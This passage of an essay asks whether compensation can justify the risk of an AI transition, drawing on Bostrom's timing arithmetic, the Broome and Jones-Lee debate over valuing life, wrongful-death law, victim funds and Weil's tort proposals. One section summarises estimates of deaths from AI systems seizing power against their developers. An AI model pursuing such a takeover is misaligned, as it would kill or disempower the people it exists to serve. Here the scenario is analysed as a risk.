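The average person in the middle row is not very typical. Bostrom gets the 1-in-40 annual risk of death by assuming that someone with 40 years left to live on average is equally likely to die in any year. On that assumption, 22 per cent of the people alive today would die during a ten-year wait. At Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 8 per cent would. People with 40 years left are mostly in their thirties or forties and unlikely to die soon. With the lower figure, the average loss from waiting falls from about 215 years to about 25, and most people, being young or middle-aged, would do better to wait.

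The same assumption affects how much risk is acceptable under Bostrom's formula. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a twentieth each year, the best plan for his average person is to wait just under nine years and launch with a 32 per cent risk remaining. Someone with a constant 0.8 per cent yearly risk of death would do best to wait about 27 years and launch at 12 per cent. That wait is too long, since anybody's risk of dying would rise over 27 years, but it shows how much of the case for launching early comes from treating everyone as if they were already old.

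Impatience can lead the 20-year-old to agree with the old man. If she values each year 3 per cent less than the one before, she still prefers to wait. But if she also expects life after the transition to be twice as good, she prefers to launch now rather than spend ten years in the worse world. Someone of any age who has a hard life and wants it to change soon might feel the same way.

Poverty therefore gives people a reason to prefer haste, though people in poor countries also tend to be younger. Bostrom argues that their youth does not fully make up for their worse health, so on average they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries. The girl in Azerbaijan is young and may be poor, so she might gain more from abundance than a Swedish professor, but also lose more if it comes too early and too dangerously.

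If developers launched now and the launch went well, the 20-year-old and the 85-year-old would both be alive with centuries ahead of them. Neither could say that the transition as a whole had not been worth the risk compared with having no AI. But the extra 5 per cent risk was worth taking for the 85-year-old and, unless she was impatient, not for the 20-year-old. Giving everyone exposed an equal cosmic share would ignore this difference, and so would telling them both that they had already been compensated.

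### Whether the benefits would reach everyone

All of these figures rest on the assumption that every survivor receives the full benefit, which might not happen even in a successful transition. Developers could avoid extinction and make a great deal of money without curing ageing for anybody. Any cures would still have to reach people. Bostrom's paper covers how the timing affects different people, but otherwise leaves who benefits most outside its scope.

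There are several competing proposals for distributing wealth. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts them by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce the income. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. Under universal basic services, it provides necessities such as food and housing for free. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares in companies and distributes the dividends, and with universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves.

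A common worry about basic income is that it might not last. Workers have been able to press governments and employers for a share of the wealth partly because they could strike, and a strike achieves nothing once robots do all the work. Trammell and Ho suggest that this worry may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose labour it does not need, especially the elderly. They still see why people might want a stronger guarantee, and discuss giving citizens devices that could switch off some of the machines, which would give them a power similar to striking. The opposite extreme would be to rely on the robots' owners to be generous, which nobody proposes as far as Trammell and Ho know.

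The less secure the income is, the less risk it can make up for. The earlier calculation assumed that people would receive an extra $40,000 a year for life. If a later government stopped the payments after ten years, people would have received far less than they needed to make up for the risk they had faced, and they would no longer have their labour to bargain with.

Most of these schemes also run through national governments. An American basic income would not reach the girl in Azerbaijan. A fund owned by her country could collect dividends from foreign AI companies, but only if it had bought shares in them, preferably before they became very expensive. A scheme such as the Windfall Clause could pay people everywhere, although the example in the proposal came to only about $50 a person.

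Medicine might spread more easily than wealth, since a drug is often cheap to copy once someone has found the formula, but it does not always spread quickly. Combination therapy made HIV survivable in rich countries from 1996, but most Africans who needed it went without for years afterwards. A similar delay would matter greatly to the old. If a treatment for ageing took five years to reach a man with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year, he would have about a 41 per cent chance of dying before it arrived. If he did, he would have run the same risk of extinction as everyone else and lived through the transition, but the centuries that other survivors gained would not compensate him.

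## Whether a survivor's gains can pay for the risk of death that came before

Survivors who gain extra centuries of life do so only after the danger has passed. Counting those centuries as compensation for the danger requires treating the transition as a gamble. People do accept such gambles if the reward for surviving is large enough, as a diver does when he takes a dangerous job on an oil rig for triple pay.

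Suppose a woman's remaining life is worth 40 units to her, where a unit might be a good year, and being dead is worth nothing. Someone offers her a gamble with a 10 per cent risk of death and a better life if she survives. To break even, her life as a survivor must be worth about 44.4 units, because 90 per cent of 44.4 is 40. Surviving must therefore bring a gain of 4.4 units. Her expected loss from the risk of death is only 4 units, but a gain of 4 would be too small because she has only a 90 per cent chance of receiving it.

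*Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) derives the general formula. For someone who would otherwise be sure to survive, a risk *x* to a life worth *w* requires a prize of *xw*/(1 − *x*). The required prize grows faster than the risk. If *w* is 40 years, a 40 per cent risk requires 26.7 years and a 90 per cent risk requires 360. The 40 per cent gamble in the last section was a bad one because survivors gained only 20 years, less than the 26.7 they needed.

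From this ex ante viewpoint, survivors seem very well compensated, because their life expectancy of 1,400 years is far more than the 44.4 years needed to make up for a 10 per cent risk of death.

### Ten people and one death

Suppose ten people take the woman's gamble separately and one of them dies. The nine survivors each gain 4.4 units, or about 40 in total, and the tenth loses 40. The gains and losses roughly cancel, but the survivors cannot transfer any of their gains to the man who died. Judged ex ante, he took the same fair gamble as the others and was unlucky, but judged ex post, he lost everything and received nothing for it.

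It matters that the ten ran their risks separately. Each would also face a 10 per cent risk if someone drew lots to choose one victim, or if all ten boarded a boat with a one-in-ten chance of sinking and killing everyone aboard.

| How ten people each face a 10 per cent risk | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that everybody dies |
|---|---|---|
| One victim chosen by lot | 0% | 0% |
| Ten separate gambles | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
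| One shared boat | 90% | 10% |

On average, one person dies in every row. Someone who cared only about her own survival would ask for the same 4.4 units each time, so we can't tell from her price which row she is in. Economists who study payment for risk have mostly thought about roads, factories and power stations. These are like the second row but with millions of people, so it is almost certain that somebody will die and that most people won't. Extinction is like the boat, where either everyone dies or nobody does.

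### The sealed box

Economists often judge a government project by a *compensation test*. The project passes if the winners would gain enough money to compensate the losers fully. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, considers a project that will kill somebody. If we set bequests aside for simplicity, as Broome does, no sum can compensate a man for his own immediate death, because he will not be alive to spend it. The cost of the project is then infinite, and the project fails the test even if it would spare millions of people great suffering.

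The economist E. J. Mishan had proposed a way to avoid this infinite cost. Governments rarely know in advance whom a project will kill. At that stage everyone faces only a small extra risk, which people will accept for a modest payment. If economists add up those payments and leave out the death itself, the total is finite.

Broome thinks this device is illegitimate, because the same person dies whether or not anyone knows his name. Suppose a computer has worked out who the victims will be and somebody has locked the list in a box. The project passes the test while the box stays shut, but it would fail if officials opened the box, because the people on the list would refuse every offer. In another version, the government knows the names but has not told the victims, so it can still buy their agreement cheaply.

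Mishan's method also gives strange answers when officials compare projects. If one project will kill a single known person and another will kill a thousand people nobody can yet identify, the first has an infinite cost and the second a finite one, so the method ranks the second project as better. Broome adds that people may treat a one-in-ten-million risk as no risk and ask for no compensation. Officials in a country of fifty million could then approve a project that kills five people at random and record the cost of those deaths as zero.

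Broome argues that in each case the government takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. The man who will die accepts a low payment only because he doesn't know he is the one. Officials don't know who he is either, but they know that someone will die and that no payment would be enough for him. Broome concludes that an ex ante valuation measures only the expectations a project creates, and that the correct valuation is ex post, which measures what the project does.

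This does not commit him to forbidding every project that causes a death. He thinks a project that passes the compensation test is good if the winners actually compensate the losers, but that failing the test doesn't show a project is bad, since it can harm some people and still do more good than harm. To show that an infinite price need not mean an infinite loss, he imagines using roses instead of money in the test. Perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but it wouldn't follow that a fine day is infinitely valuable.

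Broome's claim is therefore only that a project that kills people cannot be justified on the grounds that everyone was compensated. It may still be justified on other grounds.

### The replies of 1979

James Buchanan and Roger Faith replied to Broome in the same journal the next year. According to them, the only test of whether one project is better for everyone than another is "expressed or revealed unanimity of all persons affected". On their view, if everyone exposed to a risk would rather have the project and the payment than neither, the project passes this test, even though some of them will later wish they had refused. Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes their statement of the test and sides with them.

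This justifies the diver's triple pay even if he drowns, because he knew the danger and set his own price. But it is a weak defence of an AI transition that nobody has put to a vote. People show what they will accept for small risks when they choose jobs and cars, but hardly anyone has had the chance to accept or refuse a risk of extinction in return for a stated amount of compensation. Developers would have to rely on what people would have agreed to, and, as with the film crew in the garden, that doesn't settle how much compensation is enough.

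Michael Jones-Lee, who had worked out the first formal theory of how to price small risks of death, objected instead to Broome's assumption that money is worthless to the dying, in a reply also called *Trying to value a life* (Jones-Lee 1979). Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, quotes Jones-Lee's complaint that Broome's paradoxes involve "purely selfish individuals without concern for dependents". A father about to die may care a great deal about money if it will go to his children. Linnerooth thinks this is true but only a matter of degree, since he may be more useful to his children alive than through an inheritance. The objection does not apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to inherit.

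Jones-Lee and Broome also disagreed about what the numbers measure. In Jones-Lee's theory, the values attached to living and dying represent only how a person ranks gambles beforehand, not how good or bad it is for her afterwards to be alive or dead, as Loomes and Sugden (2022) emphasize in *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety*. They add that anyone who values projects by their ex post effects faces a problem that "seems inescapable", because someone may need compensation for their own death. Jones-Lee was asking what payment would persuade a person to take a risk, while Broome was asking whether the person who died ended up any worse off. Each could be right about his own question, because a payment can be enough to persuade someone who then ends up much worse off.

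A third critic, Williams, wrote *A note on 'trying to value a life'* (1979), and Broome replied to him and Jones-Lee in the same volume. The dispute continued for decades. *Regulation, Compensation, and the Loss of Life* (2012) holds that cost-benefit analysis requires that the winners be able to compensate the losers. It rejects the standard answer that only the risk of death, not the death itself, has to be compensable.

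### Why the price changes when people know more

Hammitt and Treich explain the paradox with two people. Suppose each has a life worth 40 and the average risk is 10 per cent. If neither knows anything more, each asks for 4.4. If they then learn that one of them faces a 20 per cent risk and the other none, the first asks for 10 and the second for nothing, an average of 5. A project that would bring each of them benefits worth 4.7 therefore passes the test before they learn this and fails it afterwards.

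But the information does not change the project's expected benefit. Before they learn it, each person has a 90 per cent chance of a life worth 44.7, which averages 40.2. Afterwards, one has an 80 per cent chance of that life and the other is sure of it, so the average is still 40.2, slightly better than the 40 they started with. The price rises only because money is worth less to people who may not live to spend it.

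In Linnerooth's version of Broome's example, a rare rose needs sun to survive. It lasts a few hours in drizzle but only seconds in a downpour, so compensating someone with these roses gets harder as the weather gets worse. Compensating someone with money for a risk of death likewise gets harder as the risk rises.

Broome (2022) similarly argues in *How to value a person's life* that a risk is bad because of what may happen, so a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death is one ten-thousandth as bad as death. The compensation people demand for a risk is not proportional to its probability in this way, and he takes this as proof that compensation is a bad measure of a risk's value. On this view, officials should value each possible outcome and weight it by its probability, using the sums people demand only as evidence of how much they value their lives.

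The AI developer may still have good reason to go ahead if he can show that the expected good outweighs the expected harm. But that would not support the already-compensated reply, because it would not show that the people who might die have received anything in return.

### Fair gambles and uncompensated losers

Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute that doesn't involve money. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick asks whether people who impose a risk can justify it to each person by citing that person's prospects beforehand. He imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, so about a thousand children would almost certainly die.

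Frick defends choosing the second vaccine because it is the better gamble for every child. Linnerooth quotes the health economist Milton Weinstein and colleagues making a similar argument about kidney dialysis. They think people should ask whether dialysis is worth the money before anyone knows who will fall ill.

But a gamble that is worth taking at the start does not justify every later action. Suppose doctors draw lots to choose a few people for lethal experiments that will save many others. Before the draw, the policy might improve everyone's chances of survival, but afterward the doctors would have to kill particular people who could object. On Frick's account, a policy must be justifiable at each stage at which someone acts. An AI developer therefore could not rely on a risk that looked acceptable at the start if a test halfway through showed that the system was far more dangerous.

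Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve take the other side in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013). They argue that if you know which option you would choose with full information, you should choose it even without that information. Someone who opened a list of the thousand children whom the second vaccine would fail might think their deaths worse than a million limps. If she would think so whichever names were on the list, she should choose the first vaccine without opening it. The argument resembles Broome's about the sealed box, but it concerns the fair treatment of the worst off rather than the size of a payment.

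Frick seems right that a child's parents could reasonably prefer the second vaccine. But if the vaccine fails their child, the good odds beforehand do not compensate her for dying, even if they leave her with no complaint. Similarly, a person who buys a fairly priced raffle ticket and loses has no complaint against the organizers but still receives no prize.

With survivors, the position is reversed. They received the prize, whether or not anyone had the right to enter them in the raffle.

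### Everybody or nobody

Broome writes that in all his cases "it is undeniable that particular people who are alive now will die". Nobody could say this about a 10 per cent risk of extinction, because either everyone would die or nobody would. If people could learn the result of the transition in advance, nine times out of ten they would learn that nobody dies, and they would go ahead with the project. Officials who decide without knowing the result would be taking a gamble, but they would not be ignoring an answer they already knew.

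The full-information argument also fails for extinction. With the vaccines, the person deciding might make the same choice whichever names were on the list, but with extinction she would launch if she read "nobody" and refuse if she read "everyone". Since she does not know which is true, she has to weigh the two outcomes by their probabilities. Broome's later method also requires this weighing. If everyone's life is worth 40 without the transition and 44.4 after a successful one, a 10 per cent risk of extinction breaks even by that method, as it does for each person ex ante.

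When everyone shares one risk, people who judge it by each person's prospects and people who judge it by the possible outcomes can therefore agree about whether to take it. They may still disagree on the separate question of what extinction destroys besides the lives of the people alive at the time.

Some of Broome's objections still apply after the change. For example, he argues that if leaving the box sealed is wrong, so is relying on ignorance that further research would dispel. If another year of testing would reveal whether an AI system was safe, a developer who launched it without that testing would be leaving the box sealed. So would a developer whose own tests looked alarming but who told the public only about the cures, since people who knew the results might have demanded much more compensation or refused outright.

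His comparison of projects also still holds. Suppose one project is certain to kill a single known person, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. If everyone valued the risk as US agencies do, each would ask for about $10, or $80 billion in total. No sum would satisfy the known victim, so the second project ranks higher under Mishan's method, although it kills 8,000 people on average. Very small risks are a problem for the same reason. If people ask for nothing to accept a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction, ten thousand separate projects could each impose that risk without compensating anyone, creating a combined risk of about one in a thousand.

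Fairness gives less guidance here than it does for roads and power stations. Broome thinks it is fairer for ten thousand people each to face a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death than for one person to face certain death, even though one death is expected either way. He reports that in 1982 Britain's radiation protection board similarly preferred spreading deaths from leaking radiation across the country to concentrating them near the plant. But a risk of extinction is already spread as evenly as possible, since everyone on Earth faces it, so if spreading a risk were enough to make it acceptable, extinction risks would be the most acceptable of all.

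Broome's main point, that no payment can compensate the dead, also still holds, and extinction makes the difficulty worse. After a fatal road accident, the drivers who saved time on the new road still exist and could pay something to the victim's family. The compensation test depends on whether winners could pay losers, but the winners from a successful AI transition and the people killed by extinction in a failed one would never exist in the same world.

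Broome's original argument applies better to delay than to launching. If developers wait ten years, particular people alive today will certainly die of diseases that the machines might have cured, though nobody can name them all. No later payment can reach them either. Opponents of delay could use his argument to claim that the small sum most people would accept for waiting does not account for those deaths.

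However, Linnerooth regards taking away someone's chance of survival as morally different from declining to increase it, even when the numbers are the same. A delay leaves an 85-year-old to die of heart failure, which is terrible for him, but nobody has put him in danger. A launch endangers a student who could have waited. Broome's argument shows that both choices can have victims whom no one can compensate, but it cannot show that developers are equally responsible for both.

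### Asking for the ticket money back

Suppose a survivor claims a cosmic share as compensation for the risk she faced, and values that risk as it stood beforehand. She had a 10 per cent chance of losing a life worth 40, so she can ask for a gain worth 4.4 if she survives. But the same gamble also offered her the cures and the abundance, so she has to count them too. If they raised the value of her life to well over 44.4, she has already received more than enough to compensate for the risk.

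If a survivor judges the risk ex post, after the danger has passed, she can point to little that she lost, like someone who slept while a bullet missed her. Had the transition failed, the people it killed would have lost the most, but in her world it succeeded and those deaths did not happen. She cannot claim compensation on behalf of those people, and nothing given to her, even a galaxy, would benefit them.

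A survivor might try to combine the two views by claiming compensation for the risk as it looked beforehand and treating her gains as a separate, later event. This would be like a lottery winner asking for a refund on her ticket because she might have lost. Even if someone had forced her to buy the ticket, she could object to being forced but would have no complaint about the price.

Defenders of the already-compensated reply can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a transition carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, a 45 per cent chance that a man's life will be worth 80, and a 45 per cent chance that he will survive but gain nothing, leaving his life worth 40 as before. If death counts as 0, his prospects before the transition are worth 54 on average, which is more than 40. If he then survives and gains nothing, a strict ex ante view implies that the chance of a better life has already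 compensated him. He could reasonably find this absurd. People who tell survivors that they have already been compensated usually mean that the survivors have the cures and the money, which is not true of him.

A cosmic share is therefore hard to justify as compensation on either view, unless the benefits of surviving were too small to make up for the risk. They could be too small for survivors who missed out on the cures or the income. If a 10 per cent risk of death requires a survivor's life to be worth 44.4 units and hers is worth only 42, she is 2.4 units short. The obvious remedy is to give her the treatment and income that others already have, since a share of a distant galaxy would not meet those needs.

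Survivors who have all the cures could also gain too little to make up for the earlier risk, if the right comparison is with a safer transition. In the earlier example, developers could launch now with a 10 per cent risk or in ten years with a 5 per cent risk. The healthy 20-year-old could expect about 1,330 years if they waited. An immediate launch would be as good for her only if survivors lived for about 1,480 years, since 90 per cent of that is roughly 1,330. They live for only 1,400, which is about 80 years too few. Abundance might not make up the difference, because more money does little for someone who is already rich. A share of the resources of space might, if its energy could eventually provide more years of life.

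This is the best case for a cosmic share as compensation, and it depends on two contestable choices. She has to judge the gamble ex ante, because ex post she has the same 1,400 years that a later launch would have given her, and she got them sooner. She also has to be entitled to the safer transition as her baseline. Even then, not everyone who ran the risk would be due the same compensation. For the 85-year-old, waiting was worth only about 495 years, which an immediate launch would have matched if survivors lived for 550. He got 1,400, so by this measure nobody owes him anything for launching early.

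## Why later payment cannot reach the people a catastrophe kills

The student and the 85-year-old could compare what they had received because both lived to receive it. When someone dies, other people have to argue about compensation on her behalf, and for a long time English judges refused to hear those arguments.

### The coach accident

In 1808 a man sued the owners of a coach after an accident threw him and his wife from its roof. He was bruised, and she later died. According to the case summary *Baker v Bolton and others*, Lord Ellenborough let the jury compensate the husband for his bruises, and for his distress and the loss of his wife's company until she died, but for nothing after that. In a civil court, he said, "the death of a human being could not be complained of as an injury". A coach owner could therefore owe more for crippling a passenger than for killing her.

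In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines, Inc.* (1970), the US Supreme Court traced this rule to early English criminal law. Killing someone, even through negligence, was a felony punished by death and the loss of all property to the Crown. This left the victim's family with no one to sue and no property from which to collect damages.

In 1846, Parliament passed Lord Campbell's Act, which let families claim compensation for a wrongful death, and by 1970 every US state had a similar law. Edward Moragne, a dock worker, had died aboard a ship in Florida waters. If the ship's unsafe condition had only injured him, he could have sued over it, but his widow could not sue over his death. The US Supreme Court changed maritime law to allow such claims.

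Modern wrongful-death statutes compensate relatives for what they lost, mainly financial support. Survival statutes pass on to the estate any claims the victim had before dying, such as medical bills. In *Rose v. Ford* (1937), the House of Lords held that a victim who lived for a time after the injury also had a claim for the lost years of life, which the estate could inherit. Lord Wright admitted that no money could really compensate for a shortened life, but thought it would be paradoxical to award nothing because no sum was enough. Parliament abolished that claim in 1982.

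Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, found only five American states that allowed damages for the loss of life itself. Elsewhere, if a person with no income, spouse or dependents dies without pain, the formal rules provide only funeral costs. This applies to many pensioners and homeless people, and in many states to children. Juries often award more, but very unevenly. The awards Posner and Sunstein list range from $10,000 for a 77-year-old to $18.2 million for someone who died in a car accident. Under the formal rules, the parents of the girl in Azerbaijan might receive little more than the cost of burying her.

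Posner and Sunstein want courts to count what the victim lost by dying when they set damages. They expect their reforms to at least double the average award. That would give companies a better reason to be careful, but the money would still go to someone other than the victim.

### Two public funds

Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Szymendera (2024), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, reports that it awarded $7.049 billion on 5,560 claims before it closed. According to Posner and Sunstein, 2,878 families of people who died received an average of about $2.1 million each. That is roughly $6 billion, or about six-sevenths of the money awarded.

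Officials estimated the wages each victim would have earned and subtracted what the victim would have spent. They then added $250,000 for the death and $100,000 for each surviving spouse and child, and deducted life insurance. Awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, largely because some victims had earned far more than others.

Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in 2011 for people who became ill after working or living near the attack sites. The fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of more than $16.8 billion for over 71,000 claimants since then. Most of these claims are for illness or injury, not death. The fund's *VCF Program Statistics* (2025) list 64,732 decisions on personal-injury claims by the end of September 2025. The fund estimates that toxins from the attacks may have reached more than 400,000 people in New York, but it pays only those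 with a recognised physical illness, a rule much like the one the asbestos courts applied.

The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which Congress renewed in July 2025, compensates people who developed certain diseases after exposure to radiation from the American nuclear weapons programme. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page, $100,000 goes to each eligible uranium worker, nuclear test participant and "downwinder", meaning someone who lived in an area affected by test fallout. Claimants must show that they were in a qualifying place at a qualifying time and later became ill, but not that radiation caused the illness. Downwinders previously received $50,000 and test participants $75,000, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025).

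If the person who became ill has died, the survivors share the single payment of $100,000. The act pays less to the families of people who lived, worked or studied near waste from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A living claimant in this group gets at least $50,000, but if the person has died, the spouse gets $25,000, or the children divide that amount if there is no spouse.

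The renewed act also covers people who lived in New Mexico, where the first atomic test took place in 1945. Suppose a woman there died of leukaemia in 1955. Her children, now in their seventies or older, can apply for her $100,000 until the end of 2027, but she received nothing.

### Whether the dead can benefit

If a catastrophe kills a woman and her children are later paid, the money compensates the children. It could also compensate her if things that happen after people die can be good or bad for them.

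Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that people can be harmed after they die. He imagined a woman who spends thirty years building an institution devoted to her ideals. If it collapses shortly before her death and her friends hide this from her, many people would say that something bad has happened to her, although she dies happy. If it collapses shortly after her death, she is equally unaware of it. Feinberg saw no good reason why the date of her death should determine whether she was harmed. On his view, people have interests in their reputations, their children and their life's work that can succeed or fail after they die.

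This does not require a later event to change the past, as George Pitcher explained in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). He pointed out that if the world blew up under the president after Ronald Reagan, who was then in office, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The explosion would not have changed Reagan himself. Similarly, the institution's collapse makes it true that the woman, while alive, was working for something that would fail. The victim is the woman as she was when alive, not her corpse.

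If later events can harm the dead, they can presumably benefit them too. Michael Ridge applied this idea to slavery in *Giving the Dead Their Due* (2003). Descendants of slaves who ask for compensation run into the nonidentity problem, because they probably would not exist without slavery. Ridge argued that the debt is to the slaves themselves, and that the living can pay part of it by doing what the slaves would have wanted, such as improving their descendants' lives. On this view, a scholarship for a slave's great-great-granddaughter could pay part of the debt to the slave.

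The main objection goes back to Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because when it comes, we no longer exist. The scholarship does not change any day of the slave's life. Pitcher could answer that it changes what is true of her, but many things that become true of people do them no good. In an example from Derek Parfit, a man meets a sick stranger and hopes she will recover. Years later she does, but he never hears of it. It is hard to believe that his life has gone better because his hope came true. Feinberg's defenders have to say that the institution in his example is different because the woman had built her life around it.

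That reply supports only partial compensation. A mother who dies at 30 wanted her daughter to do well and also wanted to watch her grow up. A trust fund can help with the first wish but not the second, so Broome is still right that no sum can fully compensate the dead.

### After an extinction

The September 11 fund could pay because Congress, American taxpayers and most of the victims' families survived the attacks. If AI killed everyone, no relatives or heirs would be left to receive an award, and the institution would have no staff or students. Nobody would be left to sue, which was the practical reason behind the old English rule, and there would be no judge to hear a claim and no government or company to pay it.

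Pitcher's example comes close to describing such a catastrophe. If the world ended under the next president, everyone alive today would have been among the last people. A couple now saving for their future grandchildren would be saving for nobody. On Feinberg's view, the catastrophe would harm them in this way as well as by killing them. It might also harm people who died long ago, such as a composer who hoped that audiences would always listen to her music. So if interests outlast death, extinction is worse for its victims than the loss of their lives alone, and it also leaves no way to make anything up to them.

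A few interests might survive a person's death. If a mathematician only wanted someone to prove a certain theorem, a machine might prove it after she died. But that would be luck, and most people's hopes involve other people.

### A catastrophe with survivors

AI could also kill a large part of humanity and leave the rest alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives estimates that he describes as "pretty low-effort" and very speculative. If AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, he thinks there is about a 25 per cent chance that every human would die. If some survived, he expects that about 35 per cent of people would die, which is about 2.8 billion in a population of eight billion. Averaged over both cases, about half of the people now alive would die.

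Greenblatt thinks many people might survive because keeping them alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even slight concern for humans might be enough for the systems to spare them. A commenter objects that a billionth of the reachable galaxies could still be an entire galaxy, which an AI system might prefer to use for something else. If the commenter is right, extinction is more likely than Greenblatt estimates.

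If AI systems took over, they would control the galaxies, so the human survivors could not give anyone a cosmic share. People could hand out such shares after a partial catastrophe only if humans kept or regained control. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, for example by causing a pandemic. A share for the dead would be a practical question if humanity suffered such a disaster and still had a successful transition afterwards, but his figures do not give a probability for that.

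Suppose a failed attempt kills one billion people, and the other seven billion later settle the nearby galaxies. The survivors could give each dead person's share to that person's heirs, but disasters often kill families together. If this one killed one person in eight at random, about one in 4,000 families of four would lose every member. If it killed everyone in certain cities, a much larger share of the victims would leave no close relatives. A scheme that paid only heirs would miss many of the families that had lost most.

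A memorial trust could do something for people with no heirs by recording their names, rebuilding their towns, keeping their languages in use and continuing work they had cared about. If Ridge is right, this would pay part of the debt to the dead. Even if he is wrong, the survivors might have good reasons of their own to remember them. But most of this would cost very little compared with a galaxy, and beyond some point more money would not improve the memorial for the people it commemorated.

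Payments to heirs or trusts could not replace the years a victim lost, and a successful transition would increase that loss. A healthy 30-year-old who died in such a disaster would lose perhaps fifty years of ordinary life, or many centuries if the cures then arrived.

### People who die before the cures arrive

Even if AI never killed anyone, people would keep dying of other causes. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If effective treatments for ageing arrived five years after the danger of extinction ended, about 310 million people would have borne the whole risk and died without the treatments.

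These people might have lived just as long if nobody had built advanced AI, so the transition may not have shortened their lives. But they did not gain longer lives to compensate them for the risk. If exposure to a risk is a loss that calls for payment, they have a stronger claim than the survivors but are no longer alive to be paid.

Legislators could pass the claims of the dead to their estates, as survival statutes do when an injured person dies before trial, but the results would be odd. A man whose four grandparents died during those five years might, as their only grandchild, inherit four cosmic shares in addition to his own. Another family might have to divide one share among twenty grandchildren, and a person with no relatives might leave hers to nobody. The man with five shares would also have the cures and a very long life, so most of the money would go to someone who had already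 gained a great deal.

Letting people name an heir or a cause would help, especially if they could do so while alive. A dying man might be comforted to know that his share would go to his granddaughter or to a charity he founded. That promise would benefit him before he died, whatever one thinks about interests after death. He would have no such comfort if nobody offered the share until fifty years after his death.

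### Paying everyone beforehand

Only an advance payment can reach everyone exposed, including the people who later die in a catastrophe. It also fits the Risk Compensation Principle better than a payment to survivors. A yearly payment based on that year's risk would be fairer than one lump sum at the start, because the danger could last for years and children would be born during it.

People would need time to use the money. If the girl in Azerbaijan received $10,000 ten years before the outcome, her family could pay for a better school, a doctor and a clean well, but the same money a week before could not do much for her. A contribution to her pension would be no use if she died at 15. Payments in food, medicine or free time might be worth more than the same sum in savings.

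It would also be hard to pay enough. By Jones's figures, compensating an average American for a 1 per cent risk of death would take about $100,000. If a company could convert its full $1 trillion value into cash and give it away, each of the world's eight billion people would get $125. Governments could add to this, but a family that pays an extra $5,000 in tax and gets $5,000 back has received nothing for the risk. For most people to gain, the money would have to come from somewhere else, such as the developers and their investors.

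People might try to borrow against the wealth of a successful future. Suppose governments gave everyone a sellable legal right to a cosmic share if the transition went well. The girl's parents could then sell part of hers now and spend the money while the outcome was still uncertain. But the buyer would have to give up money today, so the sale would not make the present world any richer. Buyers might also offer very little, because they could doubt that a future government would respect the right, and they would collect only in a world where they expected to be rich anyway.

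Many people would probably prefer that the money be spent on reducing the danger. A payment of $125 would hardly compensate anyone for a 1 per cent risk of death, but a trillion dollars of safety research might make that risk much smaller. Paying people in advance also would not answer their complaint that nobody asked them, since those who would have refused the risk at any price would still face it.

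### Charging developers before a catastrophe

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Even a disaster much smaller than extinction could bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any insurance it could buy. Developers who expect to pay only for ordinary accidents will therefore take too much risk.

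Weil's answer, which he summarizes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, relies on *punitive damages*, which courts can add to ordinary compensation to punish or deter. When an AI system causes an accident small enough to pay for, the court would also charge the developer for the larger catastrophe the system might have caused. This would apply only if the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of the catastrophe.

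As a simplified example, suppose a company is about to release a system with a flaw that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At the value US agencies place on reducing the risk of death, that risk would cost people $10 each, or $80 billion in total. The same flaw has a 50 per cent chance of causing a power cut that does $20 million of damage. If a court would award $160 billion in punitive damages for the power cut, the company can expect to pay $80 billion on average, in addition to the ordinary damages. It therefore has a reason to fix the flaw before release, even though no court could make it pay for an extinction.

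American law does not currently allow this. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on injuries that might have happened but did not. In most cases, people injured by an AI system would also have to prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, and current law does not count a decision not to build the system as one. Weil would make developers *strictly liable*, meaning liable even if they had been careful, as courts already do for some abnormally dangerous activities. He thinks judges could make these changes but that legislators are more likely to approve the new punitive damages.

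He also wants developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could then train or release a system only after persuading an insurer to offer an affordable policy. This would help if the developer's managers underestimated the danger.

Other scholars expect less of lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung thought liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulated AI properly. Weil (2024) replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February 2026 at which he would again present the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

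The proposal depends on small accidents happening first. In the discussion below his summary, Weil agrees that it would not work very well if developers expected few such accidents. He also sees a danger that companies would eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. To discourage this, he wants the size of the punitive damages to depend heavily on how closely the small failures are connected to the catastrophic risk.

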